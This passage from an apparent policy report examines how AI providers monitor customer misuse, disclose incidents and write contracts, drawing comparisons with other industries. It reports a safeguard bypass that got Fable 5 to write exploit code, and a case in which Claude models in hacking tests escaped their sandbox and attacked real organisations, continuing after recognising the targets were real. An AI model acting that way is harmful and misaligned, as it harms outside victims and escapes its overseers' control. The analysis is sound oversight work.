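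The customers' contracts probably did little to help them, because Anthropic attached the data retention rule to new models that nobody had to buy. Their main leverage was that they could keep buying older Claude models instead. This milder threat was more credible than a threat to change providers. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses, so it could not easily ignore these customers.

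Competition probably also helped, but the timing makes its effect hard to isolate. Anthropic announced EFS 13 days after OpenAI's preview. The banks had already been working on the design for months, so the preview cannot have started the project, although it may have hurried the announcement. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, so a dispute with its biggest customers would have been especially unwelcome.

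The result was mixed for safety. Anthropic kept the two things it had described as necessary, a stored record and a search across requests, but gave up holding and reading the data. The two sides might have found it harder to reach this compromise if a fixed contract had spelled out the June design in detail.

The transition was a more serious concession. In August, Anthropic had called retention "essential" for catching attacks that span several requests, but from September it offered some of its largest customers the same models without retention. On Bedrock, this exemption lasts until December 31. Anthropic limited the risk by restricting the general offer to the customers' own internal applications, which would probably exclude an agent that serves account holders. It also kept checking the traffic with real-time filters and could withdraw the exemption in response to misuse. But for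 nearly three months before the beta opened, those customers' traffic lacked the protection against multi-request attacks that retention was meant to provide.

Small customers had much less influence. Help Net Security points out that the companies Anthropic consulted were a self-selected group of large buyers. EFS suits businesses that have a security team, cloud engineers and strict confidentiality rules. A business with none of these may be safer under the June rule, because Anthropic staff can read its alerts.

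Nobody in the negotiations clearly represented the people misuse might harm, such as the pensioners in the earlier example. The banks had good reasons to protect their clients' data, but less reason to care how quickly an alert about a stranger's savings reached someone who could act on it.

According to Anthropic, security professionals who find the cyber safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models too restrictive can apply for looser ones, but they must accept data retention in exchange. The June rule had offered a similar exchange, since retention came with a more capable model, but customers who were used to having both the best model and zero data retention saw it as a loss.

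### When the customer is the source of the harm

EFS and Private Safety Processing both rely on the customer to review its own alerts. This works well against a thief with a stolen key, because the customer wants to stop the thief at least as much as the provider does. It should also work against most dishonest employees, as long as they aren't on the team that receives the alerts.

Review by the customer's own security team works badly if the company profits from the misuse. For example, the managers of a lending company might have an AI agent write letters that frighten borrowers into paying fees they do not owe. If the software flags the letters as possible fraud, the case goes to the lender's own security team. The managers could pressure the team to report that the letters are routine reminders. Anthropic would know the type of harm and the status of the case, but it could not read the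 letters to check the team's report.

Anthropic's real-time filters might still block the worst letters, and its standard terms let it question the lender and suspend the lender's account if it reasonably believes there has been a violation. One alert may not be enough to support that belief, but ten alerts of the same type, each with the same reassuring reply, would be much more suspicious. The eligibility check for EFS may also keep out companies that exist only to commit fraud, but it is less likely to detect misconduct by managers at an established business.

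OpenAI's plan puts more pressure on a dishonest customer. If OpenAI suspends the account because of an alert, the lender must either show OpenAI the letters or do without the service. But an honest customer could face the same choice. A law firm defending an alleged hacker might trigger an alert with its research and be unable to share the privileged conversations that would clear it.

An outside reviewer could help in both cases. The provider and the customer could appoint a lawyer or auditor who is allowed to read the text and would check a random 10% of the cases that the customer has closed as harmless. If a dishonest customer closed 20 harmful cases as harmless, the reviewer would have about an 88% chance of seeing at least one of them. The law firm could also bring its appeal to this reviewer without showing anything to OpenAI. Neither provider has announced such a check. The check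 would expose sensitive data to another outsider, but that person would see only a few conversations, and the customer would help choose the reviewer.

### Detection and false-alarm rates

Neither company has published how much misuse its cross-request system catches, how soon after the misuse it sends an alert, or how many of its alerts are false. Anthropic has also not disclosed how much of the 30-day record each scan covers.

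Anthropic has published some figures for a different system, self-assessment, in which Claude rates a single conversation just after answering. On Fable 5, the system found 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*. Because these figures compare self-assessment with another classifier, they do not show how many harmful conversations both systems missed.

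If a 1% false-positive rate means that the system flags 1% of harmless conversations, a bank with 50,000 conversations a day would get about 500 false alerts. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take almost 42 hours of staff time every day. If five of the day's conversations were harmful, the system would catch about four of them, so fewer than one alert in a hundred would be correct.

EFS may do much better because it looks for serious misuse and can combine many conversations into one case, but it may also miss more misuse, since harm spread over many requests is harder to recognise. A bank cannot tell from the published information whether it needs one reviewer or twenty.

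Customers can now collect some of this evidence themselves. Each bank can count the cases it receives and how many turn out to be harmless. If eight banks each had 25 cases in a quarter, their combined 200 would give a much better estimate of the false-alarm rate than any bank could make alone. They could share these counts without sharing any conversations, if their contracts allowed it.

With Anthropic's permission, a bank could also measure detection in its own traffic by planting requests, as an auditor might. If 150 out of 200 harmless imitations of an attack led to Safety Cases, the estimated detection rate for that kind of attack would be 75%, give or take six percentage points.

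## Incidents, suspended accounts and withdrawn models: surveys and cases

AI companies tell the public fairly clearly what customers may not do with a model, but they publish much less about what happens once customers start using it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap by scoring 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. Two researchers scored each answer separately, agreeing 89.4% of the time, and then settled their disagreements. The companies could contest the results.

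The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, since Wan and colleagues replaced more than half of the questions and added new companies. The table shows the topics closest to safety work after release, for four large providers.

| Topic | Average of 13 companies | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
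| Rules on acceptable use | 69% | 100% | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Monitoring after release | 43% | 57% | 71% | 43% | 57% |
| Who uses the model, and in what products | 29% | 29% | 14% | 29% | 0% |
| How much customers use it, and for what | 25% | 60% | 20% | 0% | 20% |

The monitoring score covers seven criteria, including whether the company discloses major security incidents and cases of misuse. IBM met all seven, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI met none.

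IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, told Wan and colleagues that they lack information from deployers about how much their models are used and for what. A company earns credit in the index for admitting such a gap if it names who has the information, so it can score high on usage without knowing how customers use its models.

The index also offers some evidence that business customers can get information from their suppliers. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored on average more than twice as high as the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that a company building on a model takes on some of its risks and so asks for more assurances. But four companies are a small sample, and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39. The difference was largest for training data and computing power, which matter less to a bank than incident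 reports.

These scores measure what the public can read. A bank with a confidentiality agreement may learn more. One company declined to take part because it considered this kind of transparency unsuitable for a business that serves enterprises. Microsoft, which sells both Claude and OpenAI's models through Foundry, also declined.

### What counts as an incident, and who reports it

A company that wanted to report every incident would still have trouble deciding what to count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the frameworks that regulators and independent groups use to define, monitor and report AI incidents. It finds no standard requirements for monitoring or reporting and describes this as a significant gap.

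The definitions differ on near misses. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes events that almost caused harm, while the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defines an incident as requiring actual harm. If the bank's agent opened a stranger's file but crashed before showing it to anyone, the event could be included in the database but would probably not meet the OECD's definition.

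Sidhu and colleagues also ask whether a failure that recurs across many deployments counts as one incident or many. A provider could report one incident for a quarter in which a single faulty update affected forty banks. A contract that requires monthly incident figures should therefore also require the number of customers and conversations each incident affected.

Automated monitoring misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Like the earlier studies of monitoring, they find that signs of trouble are spread across several companies.

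### Four cases at Anthropic

All four cases below involve Anthropic, which publishes more about its failures than many of its competitors. They are not evidence that Anthropic has more incidents than other providers. Cases that customers and providers settle privately, which may be most of them, are missing.

| Case | Who noticed first | Who heard, and when | Duty to tell customers | What changed |
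|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse answers, August–September 2025 | Users | The public, by September 9 for the longest fault | None in the standard terms | More quality tests on live systems |
| Company locked out, April 2026 | Apparently an automated filter | The company, once it had lost access | Reasonable efforts to give notice | Access returned after 15 hours |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 withdrawn, June 2026 | Amazon researchers | Customers, the same evening | None in the standard terms | New filter, promises to the US government |
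| Break-ins during tests, from April 2026 | Anthropic, in July | Victims from July 27, the public on July 30 | Not a customer incident | Live monitoring of tests |

### Faults that users noticed before the provider

In early August 2025, users began complaining that Claude's answers had got worse, and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) confirms that they had. On August 5, Anthropic's system started sending some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for much longer texts. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers greatly increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31.

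Two other faults began on August 25 and 26. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other could leave the most probable next word out of the options the model chose from.

The routing fault affected a larger share of users than of requests. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so the fault affected some users much more severely than others.

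Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August. Its tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users' reports conflicted because the faults differed between platforms. Privacy controls also kept engineers from looking at most of the conversations that had gone wrong. In the dispute over data retention, by contrast, customers feared that the provider would see too much.

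The software developer Willison (2025) quoted Anthropic's public notice about the Sonnet 4 fault on September 9, more than a month after the fault began. The notice described the incident as resolved, with an end date of September 4. According to the later postmortem, however, Anthropic finished installing the fix on its own platform only by September 16, and on Bedrock by September 18. A Bedrock customer who relied on the notice might have stopped looking for the fault two weeks too soon. On September 12, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) added the older Opus 3 to the list of affected models.

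A large customer could have found the routing fault sooner by counting how many conversations its agent handed to staff. Suppose the bank's agent used Sonnet 4 directly from Anthropic and normally handed over 5% of its 50,000 daily conversations, or 2,500. If the fault affected 0.8% of conversations and half of those then needed staff, there would be 200 extra handovers a day. The daily total typically varies by only about 50 by chance, so the bank might have noticed within a day or two. On Bedrock, where the fault peaked at 0.18% of requests, there would have been only 45 extra handovers a day, and the bank would have needed about five days of figures to detect the fault, even if nothing else had changed. At the 0.8% rate, a shop with 20 conversations a day would have had one affected conversation about every six days and would probably never have noticed.

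Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive tests, promising to run quality tests continuously on live systems, and asking users to keep reporting problems. Its standard terms didn't require it to do any of this or to notify customers. Concern for its reputation seems to have been enough to prompt this response, but thousands of users were already complaining in public. Anthropic says that it doesn't usually share this much technical detail and did so because of the scope and complexity of the faults. Customers may therefore get much less explanation of smaller faults.

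### A company locked out for 15 hours

On a Friday in April 2026, Anthropic cut off access to Claude for Belo, a company where about 60 employees used it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that the only explanation was a vague message about a violation of the usage policy. Belo's staff lost their conversation histories and the connections between Claude and their other software. The company had to appeal through an online form.

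Belo's chief executive, Patricio Molina, complained on social media, and the complaint spread widely. Anthropic restored access after 15 hours, apparently because the suspension had been a false alarm. Tom's Hardware could not tell whether the appeal or the publicity prompted Anthropic's decision. Its report relies largely on Molina's account. Other users said they had waited months for an answer to the same form, but their claims are harder to check.

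A provider can be open with the public about how it enforces its rules in general and still tell an individual customer almost nothing. Anthropic had the highest possible score in the transparency index's acceptable use category, which includes questions about how a company enforces its rules and how often. Belo still could not find out which rule it had supposedly broken.

Anthropic could have told Belo which account had caused the alarm, and when, without revealing how to avoid the filter. If only one account was involved, it could also have suspended that account and left the others running. OpenAI's standard terms provide for something similar when an individual user breaks the rules.

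Providers can also disclose less about enforcement over time. In 2024, OpenAI explained that repeated violations could lead to a warning, a temporary suspension or, in severe cases, a ban, and that human reviewers checked its automated filters. Wan and colleagues found much less information about enforcement in OpenAI's 2025 document on its o3 model.

One case is not enough to estimate how often providers suspend innocent customers. People who deserve a suspension have little reason to publicise it, and a company that gets its access back quickly may prefer to say nothing. But even a low error rate would produce such cases regularly. If Anthropic wrongly suspended one in 1,000 of its nearly 12,000 largest customers each year, about 12 would be affected as Belo was. A bank's chance of being wrongly suspended during a three-year contract would be only 0.3%, but 15 hours without its agent would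 leave some 31,000 conversations unanswered.

Cases like Belo's also make customers more reluctant to report incidents, since a report might lead to a suspension. A named contact who can reverse a mistaken suspension at any hour would help with both problems and cost the provider little for an account of that size.

### Models withdrawn in one evening

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. The order applied even to foreign nationals inside the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. Its older models kept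 working.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which also sells Claude through Bedrock. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, Anthropic had only a spoken account of the technique from the government, whose letter gave no details, and it had to infer which report had prompted the order.

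*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If those requests came before the order, Anthropic had some warning that it did not pass on to customers.

The government feared that hostile users could get past the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only minor vulnerabilities. It later tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could produce the same exploit code. This is strong evidence about the examples in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about what a determined attacker might have achieved with the same technique.

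On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Direct customers knew the return date a day ahead, but Anthropic promised only to restore access on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as quickly as possible.

Fable 5 also behaved differently when it came back. A new filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. When the filter blocks a request, the system notifies the user and passes the request to the older Opus 4.8 model. A bank that had tested Fable 5 in June would have had to test it again in July, because some of its requests might now go to a different model.

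The government got better terms than business customers did. According to the German broadcaster DW, the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity to the government. The department can reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic fails to do so. Anthropic also promised to notify officials quickly of significant ways around its safeguards. It did not promise this to business customers, although a bank could use such a warning to switch off its agent's riskier functions.

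The withdrawal probably did less damage than it would have a year later, since few businesses could have come to depend on the model in three days. It is still the clearest example of a risk that a long contract cannot remove. A promise to keep the model running for foreign users would not have enabled Anthropic to do so, but a contract could reduce the bank's minimum spending during such an interruption and require the provider to keep an older model ready. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig also advises customers to consider whether they need to check the nationality of the people who use their AI tools. A bank could do this more easily for its employees than for account holders who chat with its agent.

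### Planned retirement of older models

Over several years, a customer is much more likely to lose a model because the provider retires it than because a government bans it. One criterion in the transparency index is whether a company publishes a procedure for numbering and retiring its models. At least six of the 13 companies did not: Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. Wan and colleagues warn that these companies' customers may struggle to understand what has changed in a new model or to make sure they are using the right version.

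Amazon disclosed more in 2024 than in 2025. In 2024, it said it would tell customers about new versions of its Titan models and give them time to switch. In 2025, it said it did not publish such a procedure for its newer Nova models, though Bedrock labels each model with its lifecycle stage. Amazon did not say in either statement, as Wan and colleagues reproduce them, how many months customers would get.

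Unlike Google Cloud's, Anthropic's main terms do not require it to give notice before retiring a model, but in practice Anthropic can keep a model in service for a long time. Opus 3, released in March 2024, was still in service 18 months later, when the faults of 2025 affected it. But a customer cannot rely on the provider keeping the next model as long, and a provider can change a published retirement schedule more easily than a signed contract.

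How long a model stays available affects how cautiously a customer can adopt it. Suppose a provider runs each version for 18 months. A bank that adopts every version on the day of its release has to move once during a three-year contract. If it waits six months so that other customers find the faults first, it gets only 12 months of use from each version and has to move twice. Each move requires new tests and may introduce faults that the tests miss. Longer availability would let the bank wait without moving so often, although the provider would have to keep old models secure and reserve computing capacity for them.

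### Break-ins that nobody noticed for months

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own test records for anything similar. In 141,006 test runs, it found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

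These tests measured Claude's hacking ability without the usual filters and involved no customer traffic. The model had to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the model it had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environment.

In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It extracted passwords, reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data, and continued even after recognising that the system was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One of these systems belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.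 A third model, which was unreleased, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The earliest of these runs took place in April. Anthropic had the records, but it generally reviewed only a sample of such tests, and only after they had finished. Once it checked the records properly, it found all three incidents within two days. It told Irregular and began contacting the victims on July 27, then published its account on July 30. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything.

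This is the most worrying of the four cases for a business that relies on stored records for its safety. The records protected no one until a competitor's disclosure gave Anthropic a reason to search them. A bank should therefore ask its provider how soon someone examines the records and what share they examine, as well as how long the provider keeps them.

If OpenAI had kept quiet, Anthropic might not have searched until much later, and the victims would probably have remained unaware. A confidentiality clause that stops companies from discussing incidents could prevent such discoveries. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two disclosures in nine days do not establish a pattern across the industry, and few other companies have published a comparable search.

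Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed as it learned more. In July, it described them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. By the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also blamed the models for explaining away signs that the targets were real and for recklessly pursuing a narrow task. Under a contract that required only one final report within a few days, a customer would have received only the first explanation, so contracts should also require the provider to send later corrections.

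The company paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and built a filter that stops a test and alerts a person if the model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access. It also planned an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

Before resuming the outside tests, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with weaker hacking safeguards to commit to new practices. Testers should verify that the environment is sealed before each test, tell the model explicitly which systems it may attack, and monitor its actions as they happen. Irregular and similar firms work with Anthropic repeatedly and need continued access to its models, so Anthropic has considerable power to insist on these practices. They do not apply to ordinary customers, whose models have the full safeguards. Anthropic said it was preparing similar practices for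 the approved partners that use Mythos 5.

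## Measured results of long service contracts in other industries

AI contracts are too new for anyone to have measured whether longer ones lead to better monitoring. Other industries have relied on long service relationships for decades, and economists have measured some of the results. Aircraft engine maintenance is a useful comparison because an airline cannot see how carefully a workshop has checked its engine, much as a bank cannot see how carefully an AI provider has checked its traffic.

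### Aircraft engines paid for by the hour

Under a time-and-materials contract, an airline pays an engine maker for parts and labour whenever an engine needs work. Under a performance-based contract, often called "power by the hour", the airline pays a fee for every hour the aircraft flies, and the maker bears the cost of repairs. In *Performance Contracting in After-Sales Service Supply Chains*, Kim, Cohen and Netessine (2007) describe how performance-based contracts are spreading in aerospace and defence.

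| Event | Airline pays for repairs | Airline pays by the hour |
|---|---|---|
| An engine fails | Maker sells parts and labour | Maker pays for the repair and loses hourly fees |
| A careful check prevents a failure | Maker loses a profitable repair | Maker avoids an expensive repair |
| The airline wears the engine out | Airline pays | Maker pays |

Suppose a more careful inspection costs the maker $10,000 in staff time that it cannot bill, and lowers the chance of a $500,000 repair by four percentage points. If the maker pays for repairs, the inspection saves it $20,000 on average, so it is worth doing. If the airline pays and the maker makes a 20% profit on the repair, the inspection costs the maker $10,000 plus $4,000 in expected profit.

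Paying an engine maker by the hour instead of for each repair might make little difference to reliability. Regulators require planned maintenance, and a maker with a reputation to protect may be careful under any contract. After an engine blew out on a Qantas flight in 2010, the shares of both Qantas and Rolls-Royce, which made the engine, fell by roughly 10%. An hourly contract could even make engines less reliable, since an airline that doesn't pay for repairs has less reason to treat its engines gently. In a 2008 survey of people in the aerospace industry, 33% said they had evidence that such contracts improved performance or lowered costs, 36% said they did not, and the rest said it was too early to tell.

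Guajardo, Cohen and colleagues (2011) tested the effect in *Impact of Performance-Based Contracting on Product Reliability*, using Rolls-Royce's records from July 2002 to July 2007. The records covered 763 engines that had gone to a workshop at least once. Of these, 305 had at least one unplanned removal, meaning a fault forced the airline to take the engine off the aircraft. They belonged to 48 customers, and about 79% were on hourly contracts. The researchers measured reliability as flying hours per unplanned removal.

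| Comparison | Extra flying hours per unplanned removal under hourly contracts |
|---|---|
| Simple averages | 559 |
| Adjusted for the engine and the customer | 30 |
| Also adjusted for how customers choose contracts | 2,525 (95% confidence interval: 882 to 4,168) |

The last adjustment changes the answer because airlines choose their contracts. An hourly contract works like insurance, so it appeals most to airlines that expect engine trouble. If those airlines' engines turn out just as reliable as the others, the maker may have looked after them better. Guajardo and colleagues therefore estimated how likely each engine was to be on an hourly contract and used the result to correct the comparison. Across the various versions of their model, they estimated that hourly contracts improved reliability by 25–40%.

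Some of the improvement probably comes from more frequent maintenance. Engines on hourly contracts averaged 0.56 planned removals over the five years, compared with 0.35 for the others. But controlling for planned maintenance reduces the estimated improvement by only about a seventh. The rest is consistent with better work at each visit, such as replacing parts before they fail. Customers cannot see that kind of effort, so the result is encouraging for AI monitoring.

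The result is also fragile. The same four characteristics, such as the size of the airline's fleet, predict the choice of contract and help explain reliability. The correction therefore depends on an assumed statistical pattern in unrecorded factors, and without the correction the effect disappears. Failures were rare, and 82% of the 305 engines had only one unplanned removal in five years. Among the 56 engines with at least two, the estimate was similar but no longer statistically significant. Guajardo and colleagues also had no data on costs or contract length, so the study supports a method of payment but not long contracts.

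A bank could similarly pay its AI provider only for conversations that the AI agent settles without help from staff. A provider that charges by volume earns as much from a wrong answer as from a right one, and more if the account holder has to ask again. At $2 million a year and 50,000 conversations a day, each conversation would cost about 11 cents. If a fault like the one in August 2025 sent an extra 200 conversations a day to staff, the provider would lose $22 a day, which it would hardly notice. The same fault at 1,000 such banks would cost it $22,000 a day. Engine contracts involve much larger stakes for each failure, because a grounded wide-body aircraft can cost an airline hundreds of thousands of dollars a day.

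Settled conversations are also a worse measure than flying hours. If the agent wrongly tells a widow that closing an account is free, she leaves satisfied and the bank still pays the 11 cents. A fraudulent letter that a bank employee writes with the model would also count as a success. Paying for results could therefore encourage the provider to look for declining quality while drawing its effort away from detecting misuse. To avoid this, the bank could tie part of the fee to the share of planted fraudulent requests that the provider catches, which an auditor can measure.

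Engines are also easier to study than AI models. Each engine has a serial number and stays recognisably the same machine for years, and most faults affect one engine at a time. An AI provider can replace a model halfway through a contract, and a bad update reaches every customer at once, so a thousand banks using the same model provide much less evidence than a thousand engines.

### Reputation and contract form in Indian software

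The engine study compared customers of one maker, while research on India's custom software industry compares many suppliers, some with much longer records than others.

These firms wrote software for large corporations, and neither side knew how difficult a project was until work began. If a project ran late, each could blame the other. Under a fixed-price contract, the software firm paid for overruns, which protected the client from a careless firm but gave the client less reason to avoid causing overruns. Under a time-and-materials contract, the client paid for them, so clients should accept this kind of contract only from firms they trust.

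Banerjee and Duflo (2000), in *Reputation Effects and the Limits of Contracting*, tested this idea with data on 230 projects by 125 firms. As Olken (2008) explains in *Firms and Contracts Lecture 1*, they compared the type of contract, the size of any overrun and who paid for it with signs of reputation, such as the firm's age and whether it had worked for the client before. Allowing for differences between projects and clients, both the original contracts and the outcomes after renegotiation varied with these signs.

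A survey of this kind compares different firms at one time. Macchiavello and Morjaria (2015) point out in *The Value of Relationships* that such a comparison cannot account for differences between firms or clients that the survey did not record. For example, older firms might get more generous contracts because they attract more reasonable clients, not because clients trust them more.

The disputes over delays resemble those a bank and its AI provider would have over whether the model or the bank's instructions caused an accident. In the Indian case, however, a supplier had to earn a contract that put the risk on the client, while AI providers' standard terms put most of the risk on the customer from the first day. A bank with enough bargaining power could require its provider to earn lower liability, with a limit of $6 million in the first year that falls to $2 million after two years without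 a hidden incident.

However, a good record is weaker evidence in AI monitoring. A client knows when its software is late, even if it cannot prove whose fault that is, but a bank can learn little about its AI provider from two years without a report of misuse. The bank also has far fewer suppliers to choose from than a client in an industry with at least 125 firms, so a provider with a poor record may still keep its customers.

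Suppliers can also learn about a business partner from each other. Olken describes a 1999 study of Vietnamese firms by McMillan and Woodruff, who asked how much of a bill customers could pay after delivery and whether the manufacturer talked at least monthly to the customer's other suppliers. According to Macchiavello and Morjaria, the results fit the idea that long informal relationships make such credit easier to get, although this study too relied on a survey taken at a single point in time. Banks that compare notes about an AI provider would be sharing information in the same way, but as customers learning about a supplier.

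### What a relationship was worth to Kenyan rose exporters

Macchiavello and Morjaria followed relationships between Kenyan rose growers and foreign buyers over several years and through a crisis. The growers sell roses either at auctions in the Netherlands or directly to foreign buyers, mostly wholesalers. Direct sales are hard to enforce in court, because a buyer can claim that the roses arrived in bad condition and the grower can deny it. Of 74 growers in their survey, only 32 had a written contract with their main buyer, and fewer than a third of those contracts included anything about quantity, quality or delivery dates.

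The auction prices made it possible to estimate what a relationship was worth. Suppose a grower has promised to sell a buyer roses for 60 in the week of Valentine's Day, when they would bring 100 at auction. The grower gives up 40 by keeping the promise. The buyer could save 60 by refusing to pay once the roses arrive. If both behave honestly, their future business must be worth at least 40 to the grower and 60 to the buyer, or 100 together.

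Macchiavello and Morjaria applied this reasoning to customs records of every rose shipment from August 2004 to August 2008, focusing on 189 relationships between 56 growers and 71 buyers. In the season before the crisis, the average relationship was worth at least 3.84 times its average weekly revenue, and the grower's share was worth at least 1.61 times that revenue.

The size of a sale seemed to depend on these future profits. When auction prices in the most tempting week were 10% higher, growers and buyers traded about 9% fewer roses, which kept the temptation to cheat roughly constant. A relationship's value also rose with experience, by about 50% when its number of past shipments doubled.

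In January 2008, violence broke out in parts of Kenya after a disputed election. None of the growers surveyed had expected it, and those in the affected regions reported that, on average, half their workers were missing. Their sales at auction fell to about half of normal, but their deliveries to direct buyers fell by only about 16%, even though most direct buyers were paying less than the auctions. Some growers hired guards or set up camps where threatened workers could stay. Buyers could not easily observe this effort, so the growers seem to have made it to protect future business.

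Growers tried harder to deliver during the violence to some buyers than to others, depending on how long they had known them. Deliveries were most reliable in relationships with about 500 past shipments, and less reliable in both newer and older ones. Macchiavello and Morjaria explain that a new relationship is not yet worth much, while a long-standing buyer is already convinced that the grower is reliable and would blame a missed delivery on the violence. In regions without violence, reliability did not depend on the age of the relationship.

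These results are stronger than those from a single survey because the violence was unexpected and the researchers could compare different buyers of the same grower. But they come from one crop and one crisis, with only 94 relationships in the affected regions. The customs records also did not show the variety of rose, so some of the auction prices may not match the roses sold.

*Electoral Violence and Supply Chain Disruptions in Kenya's Floriculture Industry* (Ksoll, Macchiavello and Morjaria, 2021) supports part of the finding. It reports that exporters with direct relationships lost less production and fewer workers during the violence. Larger firms also did better. The paper examines the same crisis as the earlier study, so it is not an independent test.

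The rose growers' hidden effort is the most useful comparison for AI, since it suggests that the prospect of future sales can make a supplier do expensive work that nobody can check. But buyers could at least count the roses that arrived, while a bank that buys AI services receives nothing it can count from the provider's misuse monitoring.

The relationship may also be worth little to the provider. If the bank's $2 million contract were worth as much relative to revenue as the minimum for a Kenyan grower, its value to the provider would be about $62,000. With a 5% chance that the bank discovers a lapse and leaves, the provider's expected loss from not monitoring would be only $3,100. With a thousand such customers, this would rise to $3.1 million, which could pay for a sizable team of reviewers. However, the Kenyan figure is a lower bound, and an AI provider's profits may be quite different.

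The weaker effort seen in the oldest relationships could also occur between banks and AI providers. A bank that has trusted its provider for five years may stop testing it, and the provider may expect the bank to forgive a failure. Planted requests are therefore at least as useful in the fifth year as in the first. Late roses mostly hurt the grower and the buyer, but many victims of AI misuse do no business with the bank or the provider, so they have no future orders to withhold.

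### How drug companies exchange reports of side effects

Drug companies cannot rely on the prospect of future business alone to make partners share bad news, because patients outside the contract may be harmed, so they combine contracts with law. Two companies often work on the same medicine, for instance when one develops it and another sells it under licence, and a doctor may report a side effect to either. *Pharmacovigilance Agreements* (Manko Singer, Pileggi and colleagues, 2023) describes how such partners agree to exchange safety data. Pharmacovigilance is the work of looking for harm from medicines, including those already on sale.

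The basic unit is the individual case safety report. To be valid, it needs only an identifiable patient, someone who reports the case, a suspected medicine and a suspected reaction. Nobody has to prove that the medicine caused the reaction.

| From | To | What | How fast | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | Company authorised to sell the medicine | New safety information | Early enough for the company to meet its legal deadlines | Contract |
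| Authorised company | EudraVigilance, the EU's database | Serious suspected reactions | 15 days | EU law |
| Authorised company | EudraVigilance | Other suspected reactions | 90 days | EU law |
| EMA | Authorised company | Notice of whether its reports arrived on time | Monthly | The regulator's own checks |

According to EMA, the EU's medicines agency, an EU regulation requires companies to have procedures for getting accurate and verifiable reports to the database within these limits. ProPharma's *Safety Data Exchange Agreements (SDEAs) and Pharmacovigilance Agreements (PVAs)* reproduces the EU's good-practice guideline, under which a company that works with a partner should have a detailed agreement on how and by when they exchange safety information, and which of them reports to the authorities. Signing such an agreement does not relieve a company of its own duty to report.

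A licence agreement in Law Insider's *Common use of Adverse Event Reporting Clause in Contracts* requires each side to pass on any new safety information it receives that may affect what the other must report. It must do so in English and early enough for the other to comply with the law. The clause refers to whatever the law requires, so it doesn't need to list every kind of side effect.

Drug regulators also try to use the same definitions. The EU adopted a revised international guideline on reports about medicines already on sale as EMA's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), and the US version is FDA's *E2D(R1) Postapproval Safety Data* (2026). The main AI frameworks, by contrast, still differ on whether a near miss counts as an incident.

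The agreements cause problems despite the extensive law behind them. Medicines for Europe's *When is a Pharmacovigilance Agreement PVA required for a Marketing Authorization Holder* (2023), a position paper from makers of off-patent medicines, reports that companies differ considerably on when they need one. TransCelerate's *Pharmacovigilance Agreements Optimization*, from an industry group, reports that the agreements become more numerous and complex every year. Negotiations can take a long time and strain business relationships, and unclear terms can lead companies to break the rules. An AI provider with thousands of customers could not negotiate a different reporting agreement with each one, so it would need a standard version.

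Evidence on how well the system works is limited. EMA's monthly notices measure whether reports arrive on time, but they cover only reports that companies send. If a doctor doesn't connect a patient's rash with a new pill, or a sales partner forgets to forward a complaint, the company's punctuality record doesn't change. The notices therefore cannot show what share of side effects companies hear about, or how many reports get lost between partners.

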